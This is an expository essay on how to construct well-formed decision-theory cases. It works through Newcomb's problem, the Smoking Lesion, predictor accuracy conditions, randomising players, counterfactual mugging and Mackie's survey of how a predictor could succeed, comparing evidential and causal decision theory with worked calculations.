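# How to construct and check thought experiments in decision theory: hidden assumptions, consistent agency and shared information

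## Decision problems, two theories and three requirements

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what the agent wants and believes. Philosophers test its theories by looking for situations in which a theory recommends something plainly foolish. The leading theories mostly agree about everyday situations, so philosophers usually invent their own, which are called cases or hypotheticals. In the most famous case, a being predicts people's choices and either fills a box with money or leaves it empty, depending on the prediction.

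Every case has a theorist, who writes the case or judges what it is rational to do in it, and a decider, the person inside the case who has to choose. A stipulation is anything the theorist asks us to take as true when describing the case, and it may be as far-fetched as the theorist likes. A case is well formed when its stipulations are complete enough to define the question and can all be true together.

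### The parts of a decision problem

A student wonders whether to study for an exam. She has two acts open to her, studying and not studying. Two states of the world matter, passing and failing. Each act combined with each state gives an outcome, and each outcome has a utility, a number that measures how much she wants it. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives her these utilities:

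| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| She studies | 1 | −8 |
| She does not study | 5 | −2 |

The student notices that not studying is better by 4 if she passes and better by 6 if she fails. Not studying therefore dominates studying, which means that it does better in every state. She concludes that she should not study.

Her mistake is to assume that studying does not affect whether she passes. In the textbook's version, her probability of passing, meaning her degree of confidence that she will pass, is 90% if she studies and 20% if she does not. To find an act's expected utility, she multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. Studying comes to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying comes to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study after all.

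Dominance is a reliable guide only when the states are independent of the acts, and "independent" has two senses. A state is evidentially independent of an act if learning that the decider performed the act would not change the probability of the state. It is causally independent if the act has no influence on it. The distinction doesn't matter in the student's case, because passing depends on studying in both senses. It matters in Newcomb's problem, where the states are causally but not evidentially independent of the acts.

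The probabilities in these sums are the agent's subjective degrees of belief, as Armendt notes in setting out the formula that Richard Jeffrey gave in 1965. The calculation therefore cannot use a fact that only the theorist knows. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes a related distinction with a story about trapped miners. Someone can block either of two shafts, or neither, without knowing which shaft the miners are in. The best act given all the facts is to block the shaft that holds them, but the best act given what the person believes is arguably to block neither. A theory of rational choice normally aims at the second kind of answer, so showing that the agent would have done better with more information does not refute it.

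### Evidential and causal decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected value, conditional on its being performed:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

Here A is an act, S is a state and u is the utility of the outcome they produce together. P(S | A) is the decider's probability for S given that he performs A, and Σ sums the terms over all states. EDT picks the act with the highest score, which is the one that would be the best news to a friend who shares the decider's wishes.

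Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose expected causal effects are best, holding fixed what the act cannot affect. It has several formulations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* surveys. David Lewis's, from 1981, is convenient:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A and K)

Each K is a full account of whether and how the things the decider cares about depend on what he does. One K for the student is "I would pass if I studied and fail if I didn't". The probability in front of each term is now unconditional, so the decider uses the same current beliefs about how the world works to judge what each act would bring about. When the act cannot influence a state S, K can be S itself, and the only difference from EDT is that P(S) replaces P(S | A).

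That replacement usually changes nothing because, as Joyce (2009) observes, acts typically indicate outcomes only to the extent that they help to cause them. The student's studying, for example, is both a sign of a good outcome and a cause of it. This is also why intuitions about ordinary choices are little help in deciding between the theories, and Horwich's *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* argues that they do not settle the matter. A useful test needs an act that indicates something it does not cause. This can happen when the two have a common cause, an earlier fact that influences both.

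### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960, and Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. The decider faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The decider may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and keeps whatever is inside. A predictor has already forecast this choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if the forecast was one-boxing. Nobody can change the contents now. The decider knows all of this and how good the predictor is, but not what the forecast was.

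In Nozick's original, by contrast, both boxes were opaque, as *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) points out, and he described the decider as having "enormous confidence" in the predictor without giving a number. The 2008 text uses 90%, which makes the calculations possible. Here that figure means conditional accuracy, the probability that the prediction is right given the act chosen, and it is the same for both acts.

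| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the decider cares only about money and values each extra dollar equally. On EDT, one-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing.

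For CDT, let p be the decider's unconditional probability that the million is in the box. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p. Two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which simplifies to $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is. The predictor's accuracy does not enter the calculation, so CDT recommends taking both boxes at any accuracy, provided that the decider is sure his act cannot influence the contents. Some theorists think a perfectly reliable predictor makes one-boxing plainly right, since the choice then seems to be between a million and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends CDT against this view by arguing that a one-boxer who gets the million would still have done better by taking both boxes.

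Each camp accuses the other of a version of the student's mistake. Defenders of EDT say that the two-boxer reads down the columns of the table as though the forecast had nothing to do with the choice. Defenders of CDT answer that the two-boxer cannot influence the forecast, whereas the student can influence the exam result, and that the one-boxer mistakes a sign of wealth for a means to it.

The predictor need not be uncanny for the theories to part. Write r for the conditional accuracy. EDT is indifferent between the acts when

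r × 1,000,000 = (1 − r) × 1,001,000 + r × 1,000

The right-hand side simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000 × r, so 2,000,000 × r = 1,001,000 and r = 0.5005. Both theories recommend taking two boxes when r is below this value, but EDT recommends taking one when r is above it. At 51% accuracy, the expected payoff under EDT is already $19,000 higher for one-boxing ($510,000) than for two-boxing ($491,000).

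The threshold is close to 1/2 because the transparent box holds so little compared with the possible prize in the opaque box. If the transparent box holds T dollars and the opaque box may hold M dollars, the same algebra gives a threshold of r = 1/2 + T/(2M). With $100,000 in the transparent box, the threshold rises to 0.55. If both prizes were $1 million, EDT would never strictly prefer one box, even with a perfect predictor.

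The theories can disagree about Newcomb's problem without a near-infallible predictor. This weakens the common complaint that the problem is science fiction, although such a predictor may well be. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) describes predictors who rely on ordinary statistical patterns and are accurate enough to make the theories disagree. He also remarks that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus on what the decider should do.

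### The Smoking Lesion

The other famous case is used as an objection to EDT. In Egan's (2005) version, from *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She knows that smoking is correlated with lung cancer, but only because a lesion tends to cause both. Among people who have the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people who lack it. Susan prefers to smoke, whether or not she is going to get cancer. On the usual reading, CDT recommends smoking, because smoking does no harm in the story, while EDT recommends abstaining, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion.

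The story goes back to the 1950s, when, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts, tobacco companies promoted the idea that a genetic disposition caused both the desire to smoke and cancer. The case therefore reverses the causal facts that readers know to be true. *Smoking Lesion*, an entry on the discussion site Alignment Forum, calls the specifications needlessly confusing for this reason and suggests a version about toxoplasmosis instead. This is a sensible worry about gut reactions to the case, but it does not make the stipulations incoherent.

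### From a case to a verdict on a theory

Egan's argument against EDT has three premises: the correct theory of rational choice never recommends an irrational act, EDT recommends not smoking in the Smoking Lesion, and not smoking is irrational for Susan. Egan concludes that EDT is not the correct theory. The second premise comes from a calculation, but the third rests on judgement. Egan asks readers to make that judgement by setting aside their theoretical commitments, imagining themselves in Susan's position, and asking whether they would think themselves irrational for smoking.

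Critics of CDT make the same argument with Newcomb's problem. CDT recommends two-boxing, but two-boxers usually leave with a thousand dollars and one-boxers with a million. The critics conclude that two-boxing is irrational and CDT is wrong. Causal decision theorists usually accept that one-boxers end up richer but deny that this makes two-boxing irrational. They say one-boxers are rich because the predictor gave them a full box, and that the problem is set up to reward irrational people.

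A defender can also dispute the calculation. Egan attacks CDT with further cases, including the Psychopath Button. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press it, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Egan holds that pressing is irrational and that CDT recommends it. Joyce (2012) replies that Egan has misapplied the theory by making Paul settle on an act before using all the information available to him. If Joyce is right, the case may be coherent and still not count against CDT, because CDT doesn't recommend pressing.

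Both of these replies accept the case as given. A more radical reply is that the case itself is defective, and a simple bet shows why that would stop the argument. A ticket costs $60 and pays $100 if the decider correctly calls a coin toss. This case could be made defective in several ways.

Suppose the theorist writes only that the decider "usually" calls correctly. If "usually" means 55% of the time, the ticket loses $5 on average and the decider should refuse it. If it means 90%, the ticket gains $30 on average and he should buy it. A theorist who works out a theory's recommendation for the first case but judges it while picturing the second will wrongly conclude that the recommendation is mistaken, because the recommendation and the judgement concern different bets.

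Now suppose the theorist stipulates too much: the coin is fair, the toss is independent of the call, and the chance of a correct call is 90%. The ticket loses $10 on average by the first two stipulations but gains $30 by the third. Refusing the ticket therefore seems to mean giving up $30, and buying it seems to mean paying $60 for something worth $50. Any theory fails this test, whichever choice it recommends, because no possible bet fits the description. The test therefore gives no evidence about any of them.

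Or suppose that the coin is weighted to land heads nine times in ten, and that the theorist knows this while the decider has every reason to think it fair. EDT and CDT both recommend refusing the ticket. The theorist, who would call heads and expect a profit, may find that foolish. But that judgment relies on the theorist's probabilities, while the recommendation is correctly based on the decider's.

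In each version, the theorist's judgement, however firm, does not show that the theory is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that decision theory should address every possible decision problem, not just the realistic ones. If that is right, strangeness is not a defect, and an alien forecaster is no more objectionable than a coin. A defect in a case also does not support the theory under attack. It removes one objection, and a repaired version of the case may restore that objection.

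### Three requirements

In September 2009 a pseudonymous critic published a short online essay that set rules for cases of this kind. It contains no mathematics and its arguments are sometimes quick, but it usefully collects three requirements for the theorist.

The theorist must use clear and consistent language, and must not hide a complicated operation behind a simple assumption. For example, if a problem says "a being predicts your choice", some process has to make that true, and the process may affect what the decider should do.

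The case must also use one clear and consistent concept of free will. If the decider's choice is open when the theorist applies a decision theory, it must be open in the same sense when the theorist works out what happens next.

Finally, the theorist must make all the information available to him available to the decider as well. The weighted coin breaks this rule.

According to the essay, a case that breaks the second or third requirement can be meaningless or self-contradictory, and Newcomb's problem and the Smoking Lesion each break both. The essay argues that Newcomb's problem, when used against CDT, treats the choice as both independent of whatever the predictor relied on and tied to it, and that the Smoking Lesion prevents EDT from using what the decider knows about his own desire to smoke. In the discussion that followed, the critic narrowed the first charge, placing the paradox in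 the assumptions needed to refute CDT with Newcomb's problem rather than in the problem itself. On this narrower view, it makes sense to ask how many boxes to take, but CDT's answer doesn't justify rejecting CDT.

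## Stating every condition the case depends on

If a theorist says only that someone "usually" calls a coin correctly, readers can easily see that a number is missing. In Newcomb's problem, the description can be incomplete even with the number. If the theorist says only that the predictor is right 99% of the time, EDT recommends one box in some of the situations that fit this description and two boxes in others.

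### What "almost always right" leaves open

Imagine that 1,000 people have played and 990 of them took both boxes. A predictor who forecasts two-boxing for everybody, without examining anyone, is right 99% of the time but wrong about all ten one-boxers, and never puts the million in the box. A decider who knows this expects nothing from taking one box and $1,000 from taking both, so he should take both under EDT as well as CDT.

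Now suppose the predictor recognises all ten one-boxers but mistakes ten of the 990 two-boxers for one-boxers. It is still right 99% of the time. The one-boxers all receive $1,000,000, while the two-boxers average about $11,100, so EDT now recommends taking one box.

Levi (1978), in *Newcomb's many problems*, which first appeared in 1975, bases an objection on this difference. According to Neal, Levi takes "highly accurate" to describe overall accuracy, the share of all forecasts that turn out right. EDT needs conditional accuracy, which overall accuracy does not determine when far more people choose one way than the other. Levi concludes that the problem has no determinate solution. Neal replies that the phrase naturally describes the predictor's skill, so the theorist should require the same conditional accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers, however many there are of each. This requirement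 repairs the case, but the theorist has to state it in the description.

The two accuracies do not have to be equal. Write r₁ for the probability that the forecast is right about someone who takes one box, and r₂ for the probability that it is right about someone who takes both. EDT recommends one box when

r₁ × 1,000,000 > (1 − r₂) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

which simplifies to r₁ + r₂ > 1.001. A predictor who ignores the players and forecasts one-boxing for a fixed share of them always has r₁ + r₂ = 1, whatever the share. To make EDT recommend one box, the predictor therefore only has to do slightly better than someone who pays no attention.

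A predictor's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether EDT recommends taking one box. Suppose the predictor is right about 50% of one-boxers and 60% of two-boxers. If 990 of every 1,000 people take two boxes, it is right a little under 60% of the time overall. EDT recommends one box, because the expected payoff is $500,000, compared with $401,000 for two. The earlier predictor, which was right 99% of the time because it always forecast two-boxing, gave EDT no reason to recommend one box.

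A track record can leave the same gap. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an online explainer, suggests making "excellent predictor" precise by supposing 67 earlier games without a mistake. If all 67 players took both boxes, that record doesn't show how well the predictor recognises one-boxers. Gallow avoids this problem in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of an essay collection. In his version, the decider chooses whether to hand £1,000 to an "evil genius" who has already written him a cheque based on her forecast. Gallow specifies that the decider is 60% sure of a correct forecast if he pays and 60% sure if he does not, and that her reliability is the same for payers and non-payers.

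### Whether the story mixes two games

Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that the usual description of Newcomb's problem combines two different games. They call the one-boxer "Fearful" and the two-boxer "Realist". Fearful assumes that the predictor controls how closely forecasts match choices, while the player controls only how likely he is to take each option. Realist assumes that the player can choose with whatever probabilities he likes, regardless of the forecast, while the predictor controls only how likely each forecast is. One-boxing is best in Fearful's game, and two-boxing is best in Realist's.

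Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once. An example with 1,000 players shows why. In it, 250 players take one box and 750 take both, and the predictor is correct for 90% of each group.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Took both boxes | 75 | 675 | 750 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Under Realist's assumption, the same share of players should take both boxes whatever the forecast. In the table, 25% of players forecast to take one box take both, compared with about 96% of players forecast to take both. The shares can match only if the predictor has no skill or everyone chooses the same way. Wolpert and Benford therefore consider the accuracy figure a distraction, because the two games conflict at almost any accuracy. They conclude that Newcomb's question is "not properly posed" and has a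 unique answer once the theorist specifies which game the player is in.

They sharpen the contrast by reversing the order of events, which leaves their mathematics unchanged. In this version, the predictor fills the boxes after the player chooses, using evidence about the choice. Fearful worries that the predictor can observe him, while Realist has to believe he can hide his choice so well that the predictor can only guess.

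Neal answers that Realist's game leaves out the predictor's skill, the defining feature of Newcomb's problem. He adds that the case for two-boxing does not need Realist's assumption, because CDT requires only causal independence.

Both theories can accept every number in the table above, but they differ over which probabilities should guide the choice. EDT uses the separate rows for one-boxers and two-boxers. The million is there for 225 of the 250 one-boxers and 75 of the 750 two-boxers, so one-boxing is again worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. CDT uses the bottom row. A player who considers himself typical gives the million a probability of 300/1,000, which makes one-boxing worth $300,000 and two-boxing $301,000.

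Neal's reply therefore seems right as a defence of CDT. Wolpert and Benford's proof still refutes a two-boxer who says his choice is free and so has no statistical connection with the forecast. Calling the forecast "independent" encourages that mistake, which the theorist can prevent by saying that the forecast is correlated with the choice but not caused by it.

### Neal's thirteen conditions

Neal wants versions of Newcomb's problem that someone could actually stage, so he lists thirteen conditions, lettered (a) to (m), that such a version must meet. He says that authors seldom or never state some of them.

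Conditions (a) and (b) require the players to be human beings from a population that includes people who end up taking one box, people who end up taking both, and people inclined to think carefully. The theorist may restrict the population, for example to readers of a book on decision theory, but must not remove any of these groups. Neal points out that perfectly rational players would all make the same choice, which would make forecasting trivial. Under condition (c), the predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. If the choice could cause the earlier forecast, CDT too would recommend taking one box.

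Conditions (d) to (h) set the order of events. The predictor examines the player without altering how he thinks. It then makes its forecast and fills the boxes, and nobody can change the contents afterwards. Next the player has plenty of time to think, with pencil and paper if he wants them. He may have considered the question before, but he is free to reach a different conclusion now. Finally, he takes one box or both and keeps the contents.

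The thinking time matters because deliberation before the predictor fills the boxes might influence the forecast. Neal therefore rejects Slezak's proposal to use brain signals that reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it, which would leave the player less than half a second to deliberate. The freedom to reconsider is more disputed. Spohn holds that deliberation only brings out a view the player already had, so the player has in effect decided before the forecast. Neal thinks this contradicts the ordinary experience of changing one's mind.

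Condition (i) requires the forecast to be equally accurate given either choice, as an outside observer would estimate from past games. Conditions (j) and (k) concern the player's beliefs. He believes he knows the whole set-up, including the forecast's accuracy but not the forecast itself, and is confident enough to ignore the possibility that he is mistaken. Nothing else he knows, such as where he lives or how his deliberation is going, should change his probability that the forecast is right, given either choice.

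A player may accept condition (i) but not (k), believing that the predictor is right about 90% of people but that he belongs to an unusual 10%. EDT uses the player's own probabilities, so the 90% figure alone would not determine what it recommends to him. Neal observes that higher accuracy makes (k) easier to believe, since few players could think themselves part of a special 0.01%.

Under (l), the player cares only about money and values each extra dollar equally. Under (m), he cares only about this game. He has no wish to influence later forecasts, to help other players or to protect the predictor's wealth.

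Real games would never meet these conditions exactly. Neal lets the probabilities in (i) and (k) vary slightly, and he allows a few players to have strange desires or beliefs. But if the players who follow the theories being tested fail the conditions, the case is not a valid Newcomb problem.

### How Joyce's and Bermúdez's conditions differ

James Joyce gives a shorter list of five conditions in his contribution to the 2018 collection that Gallow reviews. Neal matches three of them to his own conditions on timing, accuracy, the player's beliefs and the freedom to reconsider. The other two concern how the predictor works. For each possible act there is a type of brain state, and the player is certain he will perform the act if and only if he was in that state earlier. The player also believes the forecast is correlated with the brain state.

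Neal considers this too restrictive, because a predictor might rely on other evidence, such as the player's age or school grades. He adds that examining a brain state would not by itself guarantee a reliable forecast. Joyce's list is looser than Neal's in one respect, because it allows the predictor's accuracy to differ between one-boxers and two-boxers. This is harmless because EDT's recommendation depends only on the sum r₁ + r₂.

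José Luis Bermúdez, in the same collection, makes disagreement between EDT and CDT part of the definition of a Newcomb problem, whereas on Joyce's list it follows from the other conditions. Gallow uses voting to show why this difference matters. Someone who goes to the polls gains evidence that like-minded people are going too, although one vote is very unlikely to change the result. Bermúdez agrees that people face such choices but denies that these choices are Newcomb problems. He thinks a realistic decider can gather the available evidence before choosing. The choice then provides no new evidence, so EDT and CDT recommend the same option.

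Two people could therefore agree about every fact of an election and still disagree about whether voters face a Newcomb problem. Gallow finds the same confusion elsewhere in the collection. Price and Liu argue that the decider in Newcomb's problem should regard his choice as causing the forecast. EDT and CDT would then recommend the same choice, so the case Price and Liu call "Newcomb's problem" is not a Newcomb problem by Joyce's or Bermúdez's standards.

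A theorist building a case does better to describe the situation first and calculate the recommendations afterwards. If the definition requires EDT and CDT to disagree, the theorist cannot classify a case before settling what EDT recommends, which is often the point in dispute. Bermúdez's requirement is still a sensible check on the finished case, because a case in which both theories recommend the same act cannot help anyone choose between them.

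### Players who choose at random

Most descriptions of Newcomb's problem do not say what happens to a player who decides by tossing a coin. Nozick specified in a note to his original paper that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the player to randomise. Arbital credits this condition to Newcomb. Neal finds it unmotivated and compares it to a rule that empties the box for anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating.

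The case must include some rule for players who randomise, even if Nozick's clause is arbitrary. Suppose that the predictor is 90% accurate about players who do not randomise, and that it recognises those who will toss a fair coin. Under Nozick's clause, it leaves the box empty for them, and tossing is worth $500 on average. Under a rule that fills the box, tossing is worth $1,000,500. One-boxing is worth $900,000 by EDT's calculation, so EDT recommends one-boxing under Nozick's clause and the coin under the other rule. CDT recommends taking both boxes under either rule, because that earns $500 more on average than the coin, whatever the box contains.

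Neal's own example shows how randomising can violate the condition on the player's beliefs. Every player uses a random device. Half set it to choose one box with probability 0.8, and half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly but cannot predict the device's output. It forecasts one box for everyone in the 0.8 group and two for everyone in the 0.2 group.

With 500 players in each group, the 0.8 group should contain about 400 of the 500 one-boxers, and the 0.2 group about 400 of the 500 two-boxers. The predictor is then right for about 80% of one-boxers and about 80% of two-boxers, as condition (i) requires. But a player who has set his device to 0.8 can work out that the forecast was one-boxing and that the million is in the box. He knows the forecast is certainly right if he takes one box and certainly wrong if he takes both. This breaks condition (k),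 and under EDT he should now ignore the device and take both boxes.

Neal suggests a weaker condition for such cases. Before the player knows what the device will select, his probability that the forecast will be right should equal the stated accuracy. The player in the 0.8 group meets this condition, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

EDT and CDT still disagree about how to set the device if the player will obey it. A player who sets it to 0.8 gets the million plus a 20% chance of the extra $1,000, for an expected value of $1,000,200. A player who sets it to 0.2 gets an empty box and an 80% chance of $1,000, for an expected value of $800. So EDT prefers 0.8. CDT prefers 0.2, because it is worth $600 more whatever the opaque box contains. The theorist has to say whether the question is how to set the device or which boxes to take afterwards.

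Neal also mentions a rule from Scott Aaronson that avoids penalising players who randomise. If the predictor expects someone to take one box with probability p, it puts in the million with probability p. EDT then recommends p = 1 and CDT recommends p = 0, so the two theories still conflict. But the predictor's accuracy can fall to 1/2, so under this rule the predictor can't also be described as highly accurate for every player.

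The case also needs to define "random". A player could decide to take one box if the digits of his phone number add up to an even number. He does not know the answer until he does the sum, but a predictor who knows the number and can foresee the method can work it out in advance.

### Counterfactual mugging

Missing details can matter just as much when the decider knows the state of the world. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the decider for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays him $10,000, but only if it predicted that he would pay on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks for the money.

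Before the toss, assuming a perfect predictor, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. After the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing. The online essay *Decision Theory is multifaceted* argues that the description of the case does not settle which calculation the decider should use.

Telling him to maximise expected value "from the start" does not help unless we specify when the start is. The essay considers several answers: the moment of decision, the decider's first conscious moment, and the beginning of the universe. If the calculation starts at the moment of decision, after the coin has landed, refusing looks best again. If it starts at the beginning of the universe, nearly everything the decider has learned, like the result of the coin toss, becomes one possible outcome among many.

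The wording of the final question can also change the answer. In the discussion below the essay, its author contrasts a description that sets out the game and then asks "What do you do?" with one that says the coin has already landed tails. The first version seems to call for the calculation made before the toss, and the second for the one made afterwards.

The author and a commenter also disagreed about a symmetrical variant, in which the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands and pays $10,000 if the decider would have paid on the other outcome. Someone who pays either way always gains $9,900. The author thought a decider who sees heads could refuse and still be someone who would have paid on tails, which would earn him the full $10,000. The commenter replied that someone who refuses after seeing the coin would refuse on either side, and so would get nothing. Which of them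 is right depends on whether the decider's response to one outcome fixes his response to the other, which the description leaves open.

Other omissions in the original case are easier to fix. If the decider first hears of the game after the coin lands tails, and will never play again, EDT and CDT both recommend refusing. If, before the toss and the forecast, he can bind himself to pay, both recommend doing so. If the predictor will return and judge him by his record, paying now may earn him more than $100 later, so CDT can recommend paying.

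The predictor's accuracy affects the calculation made before the toss. Suppose the predictor is right with probability r about payers and refusers alike. A policy of paying is worth $5,000 × r − $50, and a policy of refusing is worth $5,000 × (1 − r). Paying is better only when r is above 0.505.

### Varying the unstated facts

No theorist can list every fact about an imaginary situation, but most of those facts do not matter. To find the ones that do, the theorist can start from the inputs to EDT and CDT: the available acts, the utilities of the outcomes, the decider's probabilities, and what the decider's act can influence. For each input, the theorist asks what the description leaves open, changes one such fact at a time, and recalculates each theory's recommendation. If a recommendation changes, the description has to state that fact.

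Here is the test applied to Newcomb's problem with a conditional accuracy of 90%:

| Fact supplied | EDT recommends | CDT recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Money has equal value throughout, and there is only one game | One box | Both boxes |
| The decider needs $1,000 tonight and has no use for more | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| One-boxing today makes a full box in tomorrow's game 1 percentage point more likely | One box | One box |
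| The predictor filled the boxes a year ago rather than an hour ago | One box | Both boxes |

In Newcomb's problem, if the decider needs exactly $1,000, EDT recommends taking both boxes, because that is sure to get him the money and, by EDT's calculation, taking one box gives him only a 90% chance. If there is a second game tomorrow, and one-boxing today raises the chance of winning $1,000,000 in it by 0.01, CDT recommends one-boxing today, because the expected gain of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 exceeds the $1,000 given up. The theorist can leave out the date on which the predictor filled the boxes, because it makes no difference to either theory as long as it came before the deliberation.

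A theorist who changes one fact at a time can miss facts that matter only in combination. For example, the number of players who take one box matters to EDT's recommendation if the description gives only the predictor's overall accuracy, as Levi's objection shows, but not if it gives both conditional accuracies.

The theorist should also check whether a change affects the intuitive judgement the case is meant to draw out. David Lewis, in *Prisoners Dilemma*, says the disagreement does not depend on the predictor being extremely reliable, and the threshold of 0.5005 supports him. But Nozick thought it crucial that the predictor is almost certainly right, and presumed that at 60% accuracy everyone would take both boxes. Neal believes that many people would still take only one. The theorist therefore has to state the predictor's accuracy even when it does not change what any theory recommends.

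## Explaining how the prediction or correlation comes about

Suppose two predictors have the same record. Nine in ten of their one-boxers found $1,000,000 in the opaque box, and nine in ten of their two-boxers found it empty. The first predictor examines the player, fills the boxes and leaves. The second always puts the $1,000,000 in the opaque box and fits a trapdoor underneath, which should open only if the player reaches for the transparent box. The trapdoor is faulty, so it stays shut for a tenth of two-boxers and opens for a tenth of one-boxers.

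EDT values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000 in both games. CDT recommends taking both boxes in the first game, where nothing the player does can affect the contents. In the second game CDT recommends one-boxing, as EDT does, because reaching for the transparent box usually makes the million disappear. A theorist who gives only the accuracy therefore leaves out information needed to apply CDT, namely the mechanism that makes the choice correlate with the prediction.

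The mechanism can matter for EDT too. Suppose a million people each forecast 20 games by tossing a coin. The chance of getting all 20 right is 1 in 1,048,576, so on average about one person will have a perfect record. A player who meets that person and knows how the record came about should give the next forecast a 50% chance of being right. This is below the 50.05% threshold, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. A record gives the player a reason to one-box only if he has grounds to think that the same accuracy will extend to the prediction about him.

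People rely on correlations they cannot explain. A patient can sensibly take a drug that works in trials even if nobody knows how it works. A theorist could similarly stipulate that the choice has no influence on the forecast and that the stated accuracy applies to this player. That would be enough for both calculations, but it would not show that any process could make all the stipulations true together.

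### Mackie's survey of predictors

Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, looked for such a process by going through the ways a predictor might succeed. He called the predictor "the seer" and cut the prize to $10,000, because he found it hard to say whether a million dollars would be a blessing or a curse. Wikipedia's article on Newcomb's problem sets out the survey as ten cases:

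| How the predictor succeeds | What the player should do |
|---|---|
| It always puts the prize in, and a hidden trapdoor removes it if the player takes both boxes | Take one box |
| The choice influences the past | Take one box |
| It learns from the player's choices in earlier rounds | Take one box |
| It reads character infallibly, and the player can shape his character beforehand | Become someone who takes one box |
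| It reads character, but the player can systematically fool it | Seem to be a one-boxer, then take both |
| It hypnotises every player into matching the forecast | Take both if he could, but he is not free to |
| It has an infallible psychology, and the player's character is already settled | Advice makes no difference |
| It has been lucky | Take both boxes |
| It hypnotises players, but a few break free | Take both boxes |
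| It has a very good psychology, but a few players fool it | Take both boxes |

Nobody disputes the first three rows, because the choice there influences how much money the player gets. The philosopher Huw Price told the New Statesman (2025) that everyone would one-box if they could affect what the predictor did. He thinks they can, because he regards a cause as a means to an end. If taking one box is a good way to get the million, then on his view it counts as a cause of the million being there.

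Gallow explains the theory of causation behind this, on which C causes E if it would be rational to bring about C when E is the only thing one wants. This makes the mechanism less useful for settling the choice. On the usual view, a theorist can describe the process, see whether the choice influences the forecast, and then apply CDT, whereas on Price's view the theorist must already know whether one-boxing is rational before working out what influences what. The *New Statesman* column adds that quantum mechanics may allow or even require influences on the past. Even if it does, the theorist still has to specify that this particular predictor works that way.

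Mackie concluded that "no conceivable kind of situation" satisfies everything a reader would naturally take Newcomb's problem to specify. Readers normally assume that the player can choose either way, that his choice cannot affect the boxes, and that the predictor's success is no accident. If a trapdoor allows the contents to be changed after the player chooses, his choice does affect the boxes. If the predictor has just been lucky, the success is an accident. If a hypnotist controls every player, the player cannot choose either way. If the player can shape his character in advance, the decision that matters comes before the forecast.

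The last row of the table comes closest to the usual problem, because the player is free to choose, the boxes are out of his reach, and the predictor is accurate. The predictor might detect a trait that influences how the player will reason without making his choice inevitable. The trait would then be a common cause of the forecast and the choice, which is how most defenders of Newcomb's problem think of it. It therefore seems hasty to group this row with luck, as Wikipedia's article does on the ground that whatever made the earlier forecasts accurate has no causal connection with the present choice.

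### Bermúdez's challenge

Bermúdez was also not convinced that Mackie had covered every possibility, but he doubted that inventing "increasingly baroque explanations" of a mysterious being's powers would persuade a sceptic. He examined real situations that philosophers had compared to Newcomb's problem and rejected all of them. He then asked defenders of the problem to describe one case fully. According to Neal's quotation, the description must explain how a rational decider could come to have the conditional probabilities the problem requires.

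Explaining the correlation requires more than showing that it exists in a population. A voter, for example, would need a reason to treat his own vote as evidence about other people's votes, given everything else he knows.

One of the candidates Bermúdez rejected is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. David Lewis argued in *Prisoners Dilemma* that this is a Newcomb problem when each prisoner thinks the other reasons as he does, because the other prisoner's choice then serves as the prediction. Bermúdez objects that the players in a true Prisoner's Dilemma choose independently, and that Lewis's extra assumption removes this independence. This objection concerns what to call the case and does not show that two such prisoners could not exist, although Lewis would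 still have to explain why each is so confident that the other resembles him.

Gallow offers Calvinists as another candidate. They believe that God decided long ago who will be saved, and that resisting temptation is a sign of being among the saved. It doesn't matter whether their theology is true, because both decision theories work from the decider's beliefs. The example includes a mechanism that the decider believes in, which is half of what Bermúdez wants. But it leaves open how strong the sign is for someone who already knows how he has behaved for forty years.

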